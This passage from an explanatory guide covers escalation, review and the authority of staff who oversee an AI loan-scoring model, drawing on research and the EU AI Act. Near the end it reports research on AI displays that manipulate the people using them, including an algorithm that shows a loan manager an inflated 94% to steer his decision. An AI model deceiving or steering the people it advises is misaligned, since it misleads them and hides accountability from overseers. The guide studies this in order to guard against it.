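When the florist disputed her debt figure, the clerk could follow written steps. Other problems fall outside a person's instructions or authority, and whoever notices one needs to know whom to tell and how soon.

### Three kinds of problem

A hard case is an application that the person handling it cannot decide well, such as one from a bakery whose accounts and bank statements disagree. A suspected fault is a sign that the model may be wrong about many applications, such as turnover figures arriving blank. An incident is an event that has harmed someone or may soon do so, such as an assistant putting one client's debts into another client's letter.

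These problems need separate routes because different people can deal with them. An analyst can decide the bakery's loan but cannot repair the model, and a model risk reviewer can test the model but may not decide loans. In a single queue, a clerk's note about blank figures could wait behind forty loan applications.

The deadline should depend on how quickly the harm grows. The bakery's case affects one loan, but the owner may go elsewhere if the answer takes weeks. Suppose blank figures affect one application in ten, or five each working day, and each one leads to an average loss of 3,000. The fault then costs 15,000 a day, or 75,000 if nobody acts on the clerk's note for a working week. A client may open a misdirected letter within minutes, so the advisor should phone someone before filling in a form.

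| | Trigger | Deadline | The decision meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard case | A second look would probably save more than it costs | Three working days | The client gets a date instead of an answer |
| Suspected fault | The same unexplained error twice in a day | Report the same day; first findings by the end of the next | Staff hold the affected files and decide the others as usual |
| Incident | Harm to a client, or a near miss | Report at once; someone takes charge within an hour | Staff stop the letter, payment or agent, and keep the evidence |

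A single blank figure may be an ordinary slip. If one file in 200 has one and clerks process 50 files a day, two or more will appear on about 3% of days, or once every two months. A reviewer has time to check that many false alarms, so two blanks in a day can be the trigger for escalation. If a fault left blanks in one file in ten, this trigger would catch it on the first day about 97% of the time. Eight clerks share the files, and each might see only one blank, so the software has to count blanks across the team.

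### When a second look is worth its cost

An advisor with clear evidence can override the model near the cut-off without help. The difficult applications are those where the evidence conflicts. Suppose an analyst recommends a decision on each of these and a supervisor then takes a second look. The supervisor should do so when

*q* × *S* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the second look corrects the decision, *S* is the average saving when it does, and *C* is the cost of the review. At the example lender, a review takes 45 minutes and costs 150. A correction saves 2,500 on average, as it would if the true risk lay five percentage points on the other side of the cut-off. The chance of a correction must therefore be above 150 / 2,500, or 6%.

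The lender could estimate that chance by having supervisors review a trial set of cases. Suppose they find the following, after subtracting any decisions that the second look made worse:

| Distance of the estimate from the 10% cut-off | Difficult cases a month | Decisions corrected | Average saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 60 | 20% | 500 |
| 1 to 2 points | 50 | 12% | 300 |
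| 2 to 3 points | 40 | 8% | 200 |
| 3 to 4 points | 35 | 4% | 100 |

The first three rows pass the test, so the lender should escalate difficult cases with estimates between 7% and 13%, of which there are 150 a month. The band should be wider for large loans. A correction on a loan three times the ordinary size saves 7,500, so the chance of a correction need only exceed 2%.

The percentages will be rough, because a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one.

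### More cases than review time

The two supervisors can each spend 40 hours a month on reviews. At 45 minutes a case, they can review 106 of the lender's 150 cases. Approving overrides uses the same 80 hours, so ten approvals of similar length would reduce that to 96.

If the lender escalates all 150 anyway, the queue grows by 44 cases a month. After six months, 264 clients are waiting, and the supervisors need two and a half months to reach the last of them. They could keep up by cutting each review to 32 minutes, but they would probably correct fewer decisions.

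| Use of review time | Reviews a month | Saving a month | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 106 | About 37,500 | None |
| Closest to the cut-off first | 106 | 43,800 | None |
| Closest first, but ten reviews go to a random sample of the rest | 106 | About 43,100 | None |
| Supervisors take the closest 106 and analysts the other 44 | 150 | 53,000 | 5,500 |

Reviewing the cases closest to the cut-off first narrows the band to just under two points and saves about 6,300 more than reviewing cases in order of arrival. A case three points from the cut-off still passes the original test, but reviewing it now means leaving out a case that is more worth reviewing.

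Adding reviewers is better still if the analysts have time. Having a second analyst check the first one's recommendation costs 125, so the 44 extra reviews cost 5,500 and save 9,200. They take 33 hours a month, or about eight hours per analyst. Analysts also have no lending targets, unlike supervisors.

Sampling costs the lender about 700 a month in forgone savings, but it lets the lender learn whether second looks further from the cut-off have become more useful, as they might in a recession. Without a sample, the lender would have no recent results for the cases it had stopped reviewing.

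The lender must also decide what happens when nobody reviews a case in time. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, a payment goes through if no analyst reaches its alert before the hold ends. The simulator records which payments were fraudulent even when a rule blocks them, so researchers can test review rules using outcomes that would be missing in real operations. At the example lender, the analyst's recommendation could stand if nobody reviews it within three days, since a missed review costs only a few hundred on average.

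### Referral by model uncertainty

Many systems refer a case when the model is uncertain about it. One common measure of uncertainty, which Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, use to analyse consumer credit, is entropy:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the model puts the probability of an outcome at 0% or 100%, and 1 when it puts it at 50%. It therefore suits decisions with a 50% cut-off. The example lender's cut-off is 10%, where entropy is only 0.47, so a trigger based on entropy would first refer applicants with a 50% risk, although lending to them would lose 20,000 on average. The lender would do better to refer applicants whose likely range of risk includes the 10% cut-off.

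Even a good measure of a model's uncertainty doesn't show whether a reviewer would do better. Suppose a supervisor has time to review only one of two applications. On a florist's application, the model and the supervisor each have a 40% chance of being wrong. On a garage's, the model has a 20% chance and the supervisor 5%. If the more uncertain case is referred, the supervisor will review the florist's application, which won't reduce the chance of an error. Reviewing the garage's application would reduce it by 15 percentage points.

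*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a whole team of fraud analysts. One model estimates whether each case is fraudulent. A second uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about a particular case. A program then assigns cases to the model or to analysts to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. Without the workload limits, an analyst who was better than everyone else at everything would receive every case.

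The method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives tested. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is usually all a firm has. But the nine analysts in each test were simulated, so the result doesn't show how real staff would respond to the assignments. The example lender's two supervisors may also have decided too few cases for a model to learn their strengths.

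Alves and colleagues advise against training the main model to specialise in the cases that people will not see. If half the team were ill, the model would have to decide cases that its training had neglected.

Referral by uncertainty also misses confident errors. If the software reads a blank turnover figure as zero, the model may predict with high confidence that a healthy café will default, and nobody will review the file. The lender needs data checks to catch such errors, and reviews of a random sample that includes high-confidence cases. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a related safeguard, in which analysts keep handling cases in a given range of scores unless random audits with known results support automating that range.

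### Applicants whom referral can disadvantage

Referral can also disadvantage some applicants. A model's predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in its training data, such as people with short credit histories. Suppose 100 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have recently moved to the country. If the lender refers 33 of them and 117 of the other 900, a third of the newcomers face the extra wait, compared with about an eighth of everyone else.

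Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding an uncertain prediction, so that the loan officer decides without it, with showing it alongside a yellow warning flag. They argue that withholding is harder to defend under the UK's Equality Act 2010, because it sends some groups into a slower and less consistent process more often than others. Even a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the firm can't justify it as proportionate. A firm that withholds predictions would have to explain why it did not recalibrate the model or use a flag instead.

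Flags can also do harm. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that a loan officer will see a favourable but uncertain prediction and refuse the loan out of prejudice or dislike of uncertainty. Flags that appear too often may also lose their effect. Their paper is a legal analysis of a hypothetical model, and they leave open whether flags improve decisions. They base their doubts about lenders' overrides on the study by Angelova and colleagues, which examined bail judges, not lenders.

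The lender should compare referral rates, waiting times and final decisions across groups. If newcomers wait longer and a second look rarely changes the decision, the lender should collect better data on them, such as credit records from abroad, instead of continuing to refer them.

### Whether people step in on the right cases

Without escalation triggers, a lender relies on staff to notice bad recommendations. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people do this in an online experiment with 292 participants. Participants made predictions with a recommendation from either an algorithm or another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation, while others could adjust it.

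In a study by Sele and Chugunova, participants preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and being able to adjust its recommendations raised that preference by seven percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. The researchers conclude that human involvement increased the use of the algorithm and made decisions less accurate.

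The child welfare hotline workers, by contrast, departed more often from scores that were wrong. They were experienced and had information beyond the score. Sele and Chugunova likewise expect the result to depend on the monitor's expertise, the system's reliability and whether the monitor can examine the system's inputs. Their participants adjusted recommendations themselves, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether staff would escalate one.

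The example lender should therefore let staff escalate anything that worries them, but it shouldn't depend on them to notice every problem. Software can detect a blank field or an estimate near the cut-off more reliably than a busy clerk. People are more useful for problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a client who says the business in the file isn't hers.

### Who may stop the system

The override rules allow a model risk reviewer or a supervisor, acting alone, to suspend the model. The lender needs to name one of these four people as the contact for each day, with a deputy, so that a clerk who finds a fault late in the afternoon can reach someone.

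Stopping everything is often unnecessary. Having analysts decide all 50 of a day's applications without the model, at 125 each, would cost 6,250. The suspected fault, if real, would cost 15,000 a day, so a full stop is worthwhile only if the fault is more than 42% likely to be real. Holding back only the five files with blank figures would cost 625, which is worthwhile if that likelihood exceeds 4%. Staff can therefore act on a much weaker suspicion when they can tell which files are affected.

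Employees need to be able to stop an AI agent more quickly because it can repeat a mistake many times before a reviewer answers the phone. Any employee at the lender may stop any agent, including one a colleague is using. Restarting it requires both a reviewer and a supervisor. They first check which steps the agent has already completed, because stopping it does not reverse a payment.

### When the supervisor has a conflict of interest

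Suppose a supervisor who is short of a lending target tells a clerk to enter café owners' sales forecasts without checking them. A complaint would usually go to that supervisor, so the lender should let anyone report instead to the other supervisor, a model risk reviewer, or a named board member who has no lending target. The person reporting should not have to prove the conflict of interest first.

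Supervisors can read their team's logs, so the lender must store these reports elsewhere. Anonymity offers little protection in a firm of 28 people, where perhaps only one clerk handled the file. Supervisors also assign cases, so they could punish the clerk by giving them the worst ones. The board member should check the clerk's workload and appraisal for a year after the report.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive forbids employers to retaliate against someone who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. But a clerk who reports that the model seems inaccurate may not be reporting a breach of any law, so the lender should promise the same protection in its own policy for honest reports of faults, including mistaken ones. The lender should also tell people what happened to their reports,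 because a clerk who never hears back may not send another.

### Duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes some escalation compulsory for organisations that use high-risk systems, which it calls deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system according to its instructions
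- suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the regulator
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise

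Financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the EU rules on internal governance that already apply to them. The exception mentions only monitoring, so a bank would be unwise to assume that it removes the duties to suspend and report. These institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. Six months of logs would not be enough for the example lender's own purposes, because many defaults appear later.

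The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that credit scoring is high-risk only when it concerns natural persons. Systems used mainly to detect financial fraud are exempt.

A system is still subject to the rules when a person makes the final decision. The Commission's draft makes no exception for systems with a human in the loop, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes.

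Software that decides which cases to escalate can be high-risk. In the draft's examples from public benefits, a system that flags applications for a human investigator is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay or refusal, while one that only recommends which official should assess an application is not. The draft has no such example for credit, but a lender that uses AI to refer consumers' applications should consider whether the same reasoning applies.

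Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, Article 26 takes effect on the same dates as Article 14, with the same exception for systems already in use. For consumer credit scoring, the date is 2 December 2027.

### Reporting serious incidents

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* puts the main duty to report on the provider, the organisation that developed the system or had it developed. A lender that builds its own model and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and within these limits:

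| Incident | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The example lender's reviewers should therefore save a copy of the model, its settings and the logs before anyone repairs a fault.

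In consumer lending, the most likely serious incident is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as a model that unlawfully discriminates. Under Article 73, providers of Annex III systems need to report only such breaches if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law.

Sources differ on when Article 73 begins to apply. An online edition of the Act gives 2 August 2026, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. As with Article 86, the July amendments postponed only the definitions that the article depends on, so for a consumer lender it takes practical effect on the later date.

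Latvijas Banka still lists the Commission's guidance on incidents as a draft. The guidance covers when a provider counts as aware of an incident. Until that is settled, a lender should assume that the 15 days may start when a clerk notices the harm, even if the clerk's note takes ten days to reach a reviewer.

### The escalation entries at the example lender

The deadlines for each kind of problem are the same no matter who reports it. The reporter's role determines who receives the report, but anyone may report to someone else if the usual recipient has a stake in the matter.

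| Role | Hard case | Suspected fault | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | To an analyst, when the evidence conflicts or an override exceeds the advisor's limit | To a model risk reviewer, when a figure or reason does not fit the client | Stops the letter; phones a reviewer and a supervisor |
| Analyst | To a supervisor, or to a second analyst when the supervisors' hours run out | To a reviewer, when several estimates look wrong in the same way or one is above 50% | Stops the action; phones a reviewer and a supervisor |
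| Operations staff | To an analyst, when the procedure does not cover the file | To a reviewer, when figures are blank or impossible; the software also counts these | Holds the payment; phones a reviewer and a supervisor |
| Model risk reviewer | Returns it to an analyst, because reviewers do not decide loans | To the model's builders and both supervisors, after confirming the fault | Saves the evidence; tells the board member, and the provider and regulators where the law requires |
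| Supervisor | To the other supervisor, when personally involved | To a reviewer, when the team's results change without explanation | Takes charge of helping the clients affected; tells the board member |

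## Widening or narrowing a person's authority on their record

All 12 advisors at the example lender may override the model on their own when up to 1,000 is at stake, whether they joined last week or have made good decisions for ten years. Limits based on job title are simple to run, and everyone can see that they apply equally. But people with the same title can differ widely in skill, as the bail judges did, and the judges' years of experience did not predict who was better.

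Setting the same limit for every advisor therefore costs the lender money in two ways. An advisor whose overrides gain 1,600 each has to wait for an analyst's signature on the larger ones, while a colleague whose overrides lose money can keep making them.

### Ways to adjust a person's rights

| Form | Example at the lender | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting limit | A new advisor may override alone with up to 500 at stake | None yet |
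| Certification | The advisor moves to the usual limit of 1,000 after passing a test on past loans | Test cases with known outcomes |
| Wider limit | An advisor may override alone with up to 2,000 at stake on shop loans | The results of the advisor's own overrides on shop loans |
| Withdrawal | An analyst's restaurant approvals need a colleague's agreement | Poor results on restaurants, or one dishonest change to a figure |
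| Tailored display | An analyst who accepts too many wrong recommendations sees the accounts before the estimate | The analyst's reliance on test cases |

With these amounts, a new advisor can approve an ordinary loan at an estimate of up to 11%, a certified advisor at up to 12%, and an advisor with a wider limit at up to 14%. A narrow limit changes who has to sign, but the client can still get the loan because the advisor can take the case to an analyst.

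The lender can withdraw a right after a single act of dishonesty, since the file proves it. Poor judgement is much harder to establish.

### How many overrides it takes to show skill

Suppose each override is either right or wrong, and an advisor with no skill would be right half the time. The lender accepts a 5% chance of mistaking such an advisor's luck for skill. It also wants an 80% chance of recognising skill in an advisor whose true accuracy is 60%.

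In *n* overrides, the unskilled advisor is right 0.5*n* times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5√*n*. To keep the chance of a lucky pass to 5%, the lender sets the pass mark 1.645 standard deviations above that average. The skilled advisor is right 0.6*n* times on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 × *n*), or 0.49√*n*. She has an 80% chance of passing if her average is 0.84 of her standard deviations above the pass mark:

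0.6*n* − 0.84 × 0.49√*n* = 0.5*n* + 1.645 × 0.5√*n*

0.1*n* = 1.234√*n*

√*n* = 12.34, so *n* ≈ 152.

The lender therefore needs about 150 overrides with known results for each advisor. If advisors make all 60 overrides each month, at five each, that record takes two and a half years to build. Larger differences show up much sooner.

| How often the advisor is really right | Overrides needed | Time at five a month |
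|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 620 | 10 years |
| 60% | About 150 | 2.5 years |
| 70% | About 37 | 7 months |
| 80% | About 15 | 3 months |

The wait is longer in practice because a third of the lender's overrides are refusals, which usually have no known outcome. Each advisor therefore adds only about three approvals a month to the record. At that rate, 150 approvals would take nearly four years, and the last loans would then need time to default or be repaid.

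A firm with more cases per person can learn faster. At the Chinese small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied, the average officer approved 792 loans in 2024. The model had advised against about 61% of approved loans, so an officer made roughly 40 such overrides a month and reached 150 in under four months.

Counting right and wrong overrides works only if both kinds of mistake cost about the same. For approvals against the model's advice, the lender should test whether the default rate differs from the break-even rate of 10%. By the same method, it needs about 180 approvals to recognise an advisor whose true default rate is 5%, and about 70 for one whose rate is 20%. Each approval by the second advisor loses 5,000 on average, so the lender would lose about 350,000 before it had firm evidence.

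It should therefore act on weaker evidence when narrowing a limit than when widening one. Four defaults in an advisor's first 20 approvals would be a reasonable signal. An advisor whose true default rate is 10% would reach four defaults 13% of the time, and one whose true rate is 20% would do so 59% of the time. Four defaults therefore justify having an analyst read the files, and perhaps a temporary limit, but they do not prove poor judgement.

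The same caution applies to the two analysts with 40 restaurant approvals each. If they were equally skilled, a split at least as uneven as eight defaults to two would still occur about 9% of the time. The lender should therefore set a date to review any limit on the senior analyst's restaurant loans, and should not record him as the worse judge.

Testing many people also makes it more likely that someone passes by luck. If none of the 12 advisors had any skill and the lender tested each at the 5% level, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed. Repeating the test every month until someone passes would raise that chance further.

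### What pooling gains and hides

The lender could get 150 overrides in ten weeks by combining the records of all 12 advisors, but the combined record would not show how accurate each advisor is. A team that is right 60% of the time might consist of six advisors who are right 70% of the time and six who are guessing. Widening everyone's limit would let the six who are guessing decide on larger loans.

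The lender can also pool its advisors' overrides by case type. If a quarter of overrides concern restaurants, it gets 15 a month and reaches 150 in ten months. It can then tell whether its staff as a group have useful information about restaurants, but not which advisors have it. The group result may be enough to set a common limit for restaurant loans.

A compromise is to combine each person's record with the team's, giving the personal record more weight as it grows:

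estimate = (overrides the person got right + *k* × team's rate) / (person's overrides + *k*).

The number *k* should be large if the advisors are alike and small if they differ widely. A value of 50 suits a team in which most advisors' true rates lie between about 46% and 74%. Suppose the team's rate is 60% and a new advisor gets 16 of her first 20 overrides right. Her own rate is 80%, but the combined estimate is (16 + 30) / 70, or 66%. If her rate is still 80% after 150 overrides, the estimate rises to 75%. The method keeps the lender from overreacting to a good first few months, but it delays recognition of an exceptional advisor.

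Test cases produce evidence faster. In the experiment described next, loan staff took about 43 seconds to judge a simplified application with an AI's help, so an advisor could judge 150 in under two hours. This kind of certification test can show whether an advisor reads accounts well, but not whether she would have learned about the garage owner's operation, and knowledge like that is the main reason for letting advisors override the AI.

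### Showing a category instead of a probability

Changing what a person sees may help where changing the limits on their authority would not. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) examines what happens when a system replaces its exact probability with a few categories, separated at carefully chosen thresholds.

People can decide better with less information if they would have misused the rest. Suppose an analyst gives the model too little weight. A bakery's accounts make her uneasy, so she would approve the loan if the model put the risk at 2% but refuse it at 7%, even though the model's estimate already reflects the accounts. If the screen shows only "below 10%", and she knows that such applicants have an average risk of, say, 4%, she approves the loan. This is the right decision in both cases, and she reaches it because the display groups an estimate she would have misread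 with estimates she would have read correctly. The display does harm if she has a good reason to treat 2% and 9% differently.

Dreyfuss and Hoong proved that, under mild assumptions, if a person weighs the evidence wrongly and the designer knows what that person thinks of the case, some two-category display always does better than the exact probability. Designers seldom know what the person thinks, and the best threshold between the categories is then approximately the point where someone with only the model's estimate would switch from refusing to approving. This approximation is good if moving the threshold slightly would not change who follows the message, and if those who follow it are typical of everyone who sees it.

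When both kinds of mistake cost the same, that point is a 50% chance of repayment. At the example lender it is a 90% chance, which is the same as the existing cut-off of a 10% risk of default.

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. In October and November 2024, each judged simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. They saw the loan amount, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. After ten practice cases, they judged ten cases under each of five displays, in random order, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. They knew how the AI worked and what threshold each two-category display used.

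| What specialists saw beside the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Exact probability of repayment | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The 50% threshold, which the theory had predicted would work best, beat every other display. The other two thresholds did about as well as no AI at all, so simplifying the estimate helped only at the 50% threshold. Its lead over the exact probability was 4 points, or 2.9 after adjusting for which applications people happened to see. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster with the 50% threshold. Even so, when offered a choice at the end, 69 of them chose the exact probability, 45 a two-category display and 35 no AI.

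Following the AI in every case would have been right 82% of the time. The AI had all the information the specialists had, so their judgement added nothing to it, and the 50% display worked by getting them to defer more often. If an advisor has seen a signed contract that the AI has not, a display that made her defer more could prevent a good override. However, Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no benefit from categories over full disclosure when members of the public checked facts.

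The example lender should keep showing advisors the exact estimate, because they need it to judge how strong their evidence must be. On cases where nobody knows anything beyond the file, it could try showing analysts "above 10%" or "below 10%" instead.

### Personal thresholds

The AI's effect varied widely among the specialists. Without AI, those with less experience were 8 points less accurate than their colleagues, and using it closed about half of that gap. Men and women did equally well unaided, but the 50% display raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by only 2.6.

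Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore estimated how each specialist weighed the AI's message under each display. Ten decisions per display were too few to estimate this from one person's results alone, so their model also used the results of similar colleagues, as the combined estimate above uses the team's rate. They then simulated each specialist's decisions on 1,000 further applications. The threshold predicted to work best was 50% for just over half of the specialists, 70% for another 30%, and 30% for the remaining 15%. They predicted that giving each specialist their own best threshold would raise accuracy by 2.5 points compared with using 50% for everyone.

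No specialist in that study made decisions under a personal threshold. The predicted gain could be too high, because choosing the best-looking option for each person also selects some that looked good by luck. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered an experiment to test the prediction. They planned to recruit 200–300 loan staff, observe their decisions, and then give half of them personal thresholds and the rest a common display. The registration, last updated in May 2025, lists no results. Until results are available, a lender has better grounds for finding one good threshold than for maintaining 28 personal ones.

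### Systems that learn when to stay silent

Some systems learn whether to advise a particular person at all, because advice has no value if the person ignores it, does harm if they accept it only when it is wrong, and always takes time to consider. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes an adviser that uses an expert's confidence to estimate how likely they are to accept advice that contradicts them, and withholds advice that would not add value.

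At the example lender, a simple version of the rule would be to show the advice when

chance of acceptance × average gain from following it > cost of considering it.

Suppose an analyst plans to approve a haulier, but the model puts the risk at 14%, and refusing would save 2,000 on average. If she accepts such advice 40% of the time and spends ten minutes on it, at a cost of about 28, showing it is worth 800 − 28, or 772. If the estimate were 10.1%, refusing would save only 50, so showing the advice would save 20 on average, less than the 28 it costs.

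Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, built a system called TeamRules on this principle. It first records a person's decisions, how confident they were, and which contradictory recommendations they accepted. It then searches for a short list of if-then rules that minimises a total over past cases. Each case adds

(chance that the person accepts) × (1 if the recommendation is wrong) + *α* × (1 if it contradicts the person).

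The number *α* is the penalty for making someone reconsider, as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong decision. Where no rule applies, the person's own decision takes the place of the recommendation. In use, the system gives advice only when a rule applies and the person is at least 50% likely to accept the advice.

The researchers tested TeamRules with simulated people on five datasets, including one about loans. The table gives the share of wrong loan decisions when reconsidering carries no penalty.

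| Simulated loan officer | Alone | Always advised | Advised by TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice only where own judgement is weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Usually does so, with exceptions | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Accepts advice only where own judgement is strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Constant advice nearly doubled the errors of the officer who accepted it in the wrong places, and TeamRules avoided this by giving no advice. It did slightly worse than constant advice for the officer who used advice well. For the officer in between, who is probably the most realistic, it reduced errors by less than two points. These results assume perfect information about which advice each officer would accept. A real lender would have to learn that from the same limited records that make skill so hard to measure.

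Evidence from real people is more limited. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy for disclosing information selectively, and the policy helped more when participants followed the AI's advice.

A system like TeamRules poses a particular danger in lending because it will stop warning the senior analyst about restaurants if he always rejects those warnings, even though he may need them most there. The lender should at least log every recommendation that the system withholds. Otherwise the file will not show that he overrode anything, and his record will improve because the system stopped warning him.

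### Unequal cases and gaming

Comparing people's records can be unfair because they handle different cases. Suppose one analyst handles established wholesalers and another handles new restaurants, and each approves 40 loans against the model's recommendation.

| | Model's average estimate | Defaults expected | Actual defaults | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale analyst | 12% | 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
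| Restaurant analyst | 25% | 10 | 6 | −100,000 |

The restaurant analyst has had more defaults but has shown more skill, because the model predicted ten and she had six. Her approvals still lost money, so the lender should use her knowledge without widening her limit. It could ask her to assess restaurants and have a colleague apply the 10% test to her estimates.

Comparing analysts' results with the model's estimates corrects only for differences between their cases that the model measures properly. If the model overstates the risk of all restaurants, any analyst who approves them will look skilled. Assigning some cases to analysts at random would give a fairer comparison, as the court's shift system did for judges.

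Staff may also game their records. An advisor could override only in the safest cases, pass doubtful ones to a colleague, or extend a failing loan so that it does not count as a default. The lender can make gaming harder by measuring how much money overrides gained instead of what share of them were right, crediting each result to whoever proposed the override, and counting an extended loan as unresolved.

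The reward itself can affect judgement. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, ran experiments with commercial bank loan officers and found that strong performance incentives led to more careful screening and more profitable lending. Deferring the pay weakened the effect, so a wider limit that takes years to earn may be a weak incentive. Incentives also distorted the risk judgements of very experienced officers.

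Deadlines can do harm too. Chen and colleagues found that in the last working hour on Fridays, when officers may have been rushing to meet weekly targets, their results were worse by about 0.6% of the amount lent. The evidence was weaker when all the factors were considered together, but it is a reason to review limits after a set number of cases instead of at the end of a month.

### Staff who stop overriding

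The easiest way for an advisor to protect her record is to stop overriding recommendations. An advisor who makes five overrides a month that gain 1,600 each earns the lender 96,000 a year. If she fears she will lose the right to override after two defaults, she can keep her record clean by accepting every recommendation, but the lender loses that income.

The lender can reduce this fear by counting missed overrides as well as bad ones. Each quarter, an analyst could read a sample of the refusals an advisor accepted and look for evidence in the file that should have led the advisor to object. The lender should also judge a default by what the advisor knew at the time. The garage's loan had a 6.8% risk of default after her evidence was considered, so about one in 15 such loans will default even when she is right to approve them.

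Closer scrutiny may still tire people out. When the Chinese lender began judging its officers partly on defaults, their results became worse in the busiest hours and just before dinner. Chen and colleagues found no such effect in the six months before the change, and they suggest that the new policy made decisions more demanding.

### Monitoring and employment law

A record of someone's overrides is also a record of their performance at work, so a lender may be tempted to use it in decisions about pay or dismissal. The GDPR protects employees' personal data as well as clients'. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

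Annex III of the EU AI Act lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. A model that learns each analyst's habits and adjusts their authority might qualify as an AI system, in which case the lender would have to inform workers and their representatives before using it. A simple count of overrides and defaults is unlikely to qualify.

Discrimination is a more immediate risk. The statistical model behind the personal thresholds used staff demographics, and the experiment found a large difference between men and women. A lender that used this difference to give women a different display or a lower limit would be treating them differently because of their sex. Neutral rules can also disadvantage women. An advisor who works half-time needs five years to make 150 overrides, and in many firms most part-time staff are women. Certification tests help because part-time and full-time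 staff can take one in the same afternoon.

The lender should therefore collect only overrides and their results, not demographics, and show each employee their own record. A named manager should decide any change to an employee's limit after hearing from that employee, who should be able to appeal to someone else.

### Displays that steer

Tailored displays raise a deeper objection. The lender tells its analysts that they decide, while designing their screens to produce the decisions it prefers.

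*Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) works out how far this could go. In one of its examples, an algorithm estimates that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. The loan manager tends to underrate high probabilities and would treat 80% as 67%. The algorithm has learned this from his past decisions, so it displays 94%, which he treats as 80%. The paper shows that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can learn a person's habits even from a period in which it gave only honest recommendations. Its model assumes that the person has no private information, so a system that steered an advisor in this way would also override what only she knows.

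They call one consequence "accountability laundering". The manager remains answerable for the loan, although the system's designer has in effect made the decision.

Steering may also be self-defeating. If the manager and the designer want different outcomes and the manager realises that the figures are exaggerated, he will discount them, and the algorithm will then exaggerate more. In the paper's model, where each side anticipates the other, the algorithm can communicate only a range, such as "between 60% and 80%". If the two sides disagree enough, it can communicate nothing useful.

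The displays that Dreyfuss and Hoong tested also gave only a range, but unlike a display that shows 94% for an estimate of 80%, what they showed was true, and the specialists knew the threshold. A lender can defend a display that leaves out detail if its staff know what is missing and can ask for it. A false figure would also corrupt the file, because a reviewer who later compared estimates with defaults would be testing a number the model never produced.

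Users would need more than a general notice that the display is personalised. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that personalised advice from an assistant arguing for a particular outcome can change people's decisions without changing how they rate the assistant, so users may not notice its influence. The paper recommends telling users which outcome the assistant favours, whose objective that serves, and how their personal information changed its argument. It also suggests showing an unpersonalised version beside the personalised one. At the example lender, an analyst with a tailored screen could press a button to see what her colleagues see, and the log would record both versions.

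## Reviewing the model, its users and their supervisors

A log of what each analyst saw is useful only if someone reads it and can act on what they find. At the example lender, that is the job of the two model risk reviewers, who check the model, the staff who use it and the supervisors who approve exceptions.

### What a reviewer needs

US bank regulators call this kind of review effective challenge. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. It runs from the model's development through to monitoring in use. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

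A review can fail if any one of these is missing. Suppose the lender's model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants. A reviewer who cannot interpret the test results will miss the problem, and one whose bonus rises with lending may find it but not report it. A consultant may describe it accurately in a report that both supervisors ignore.

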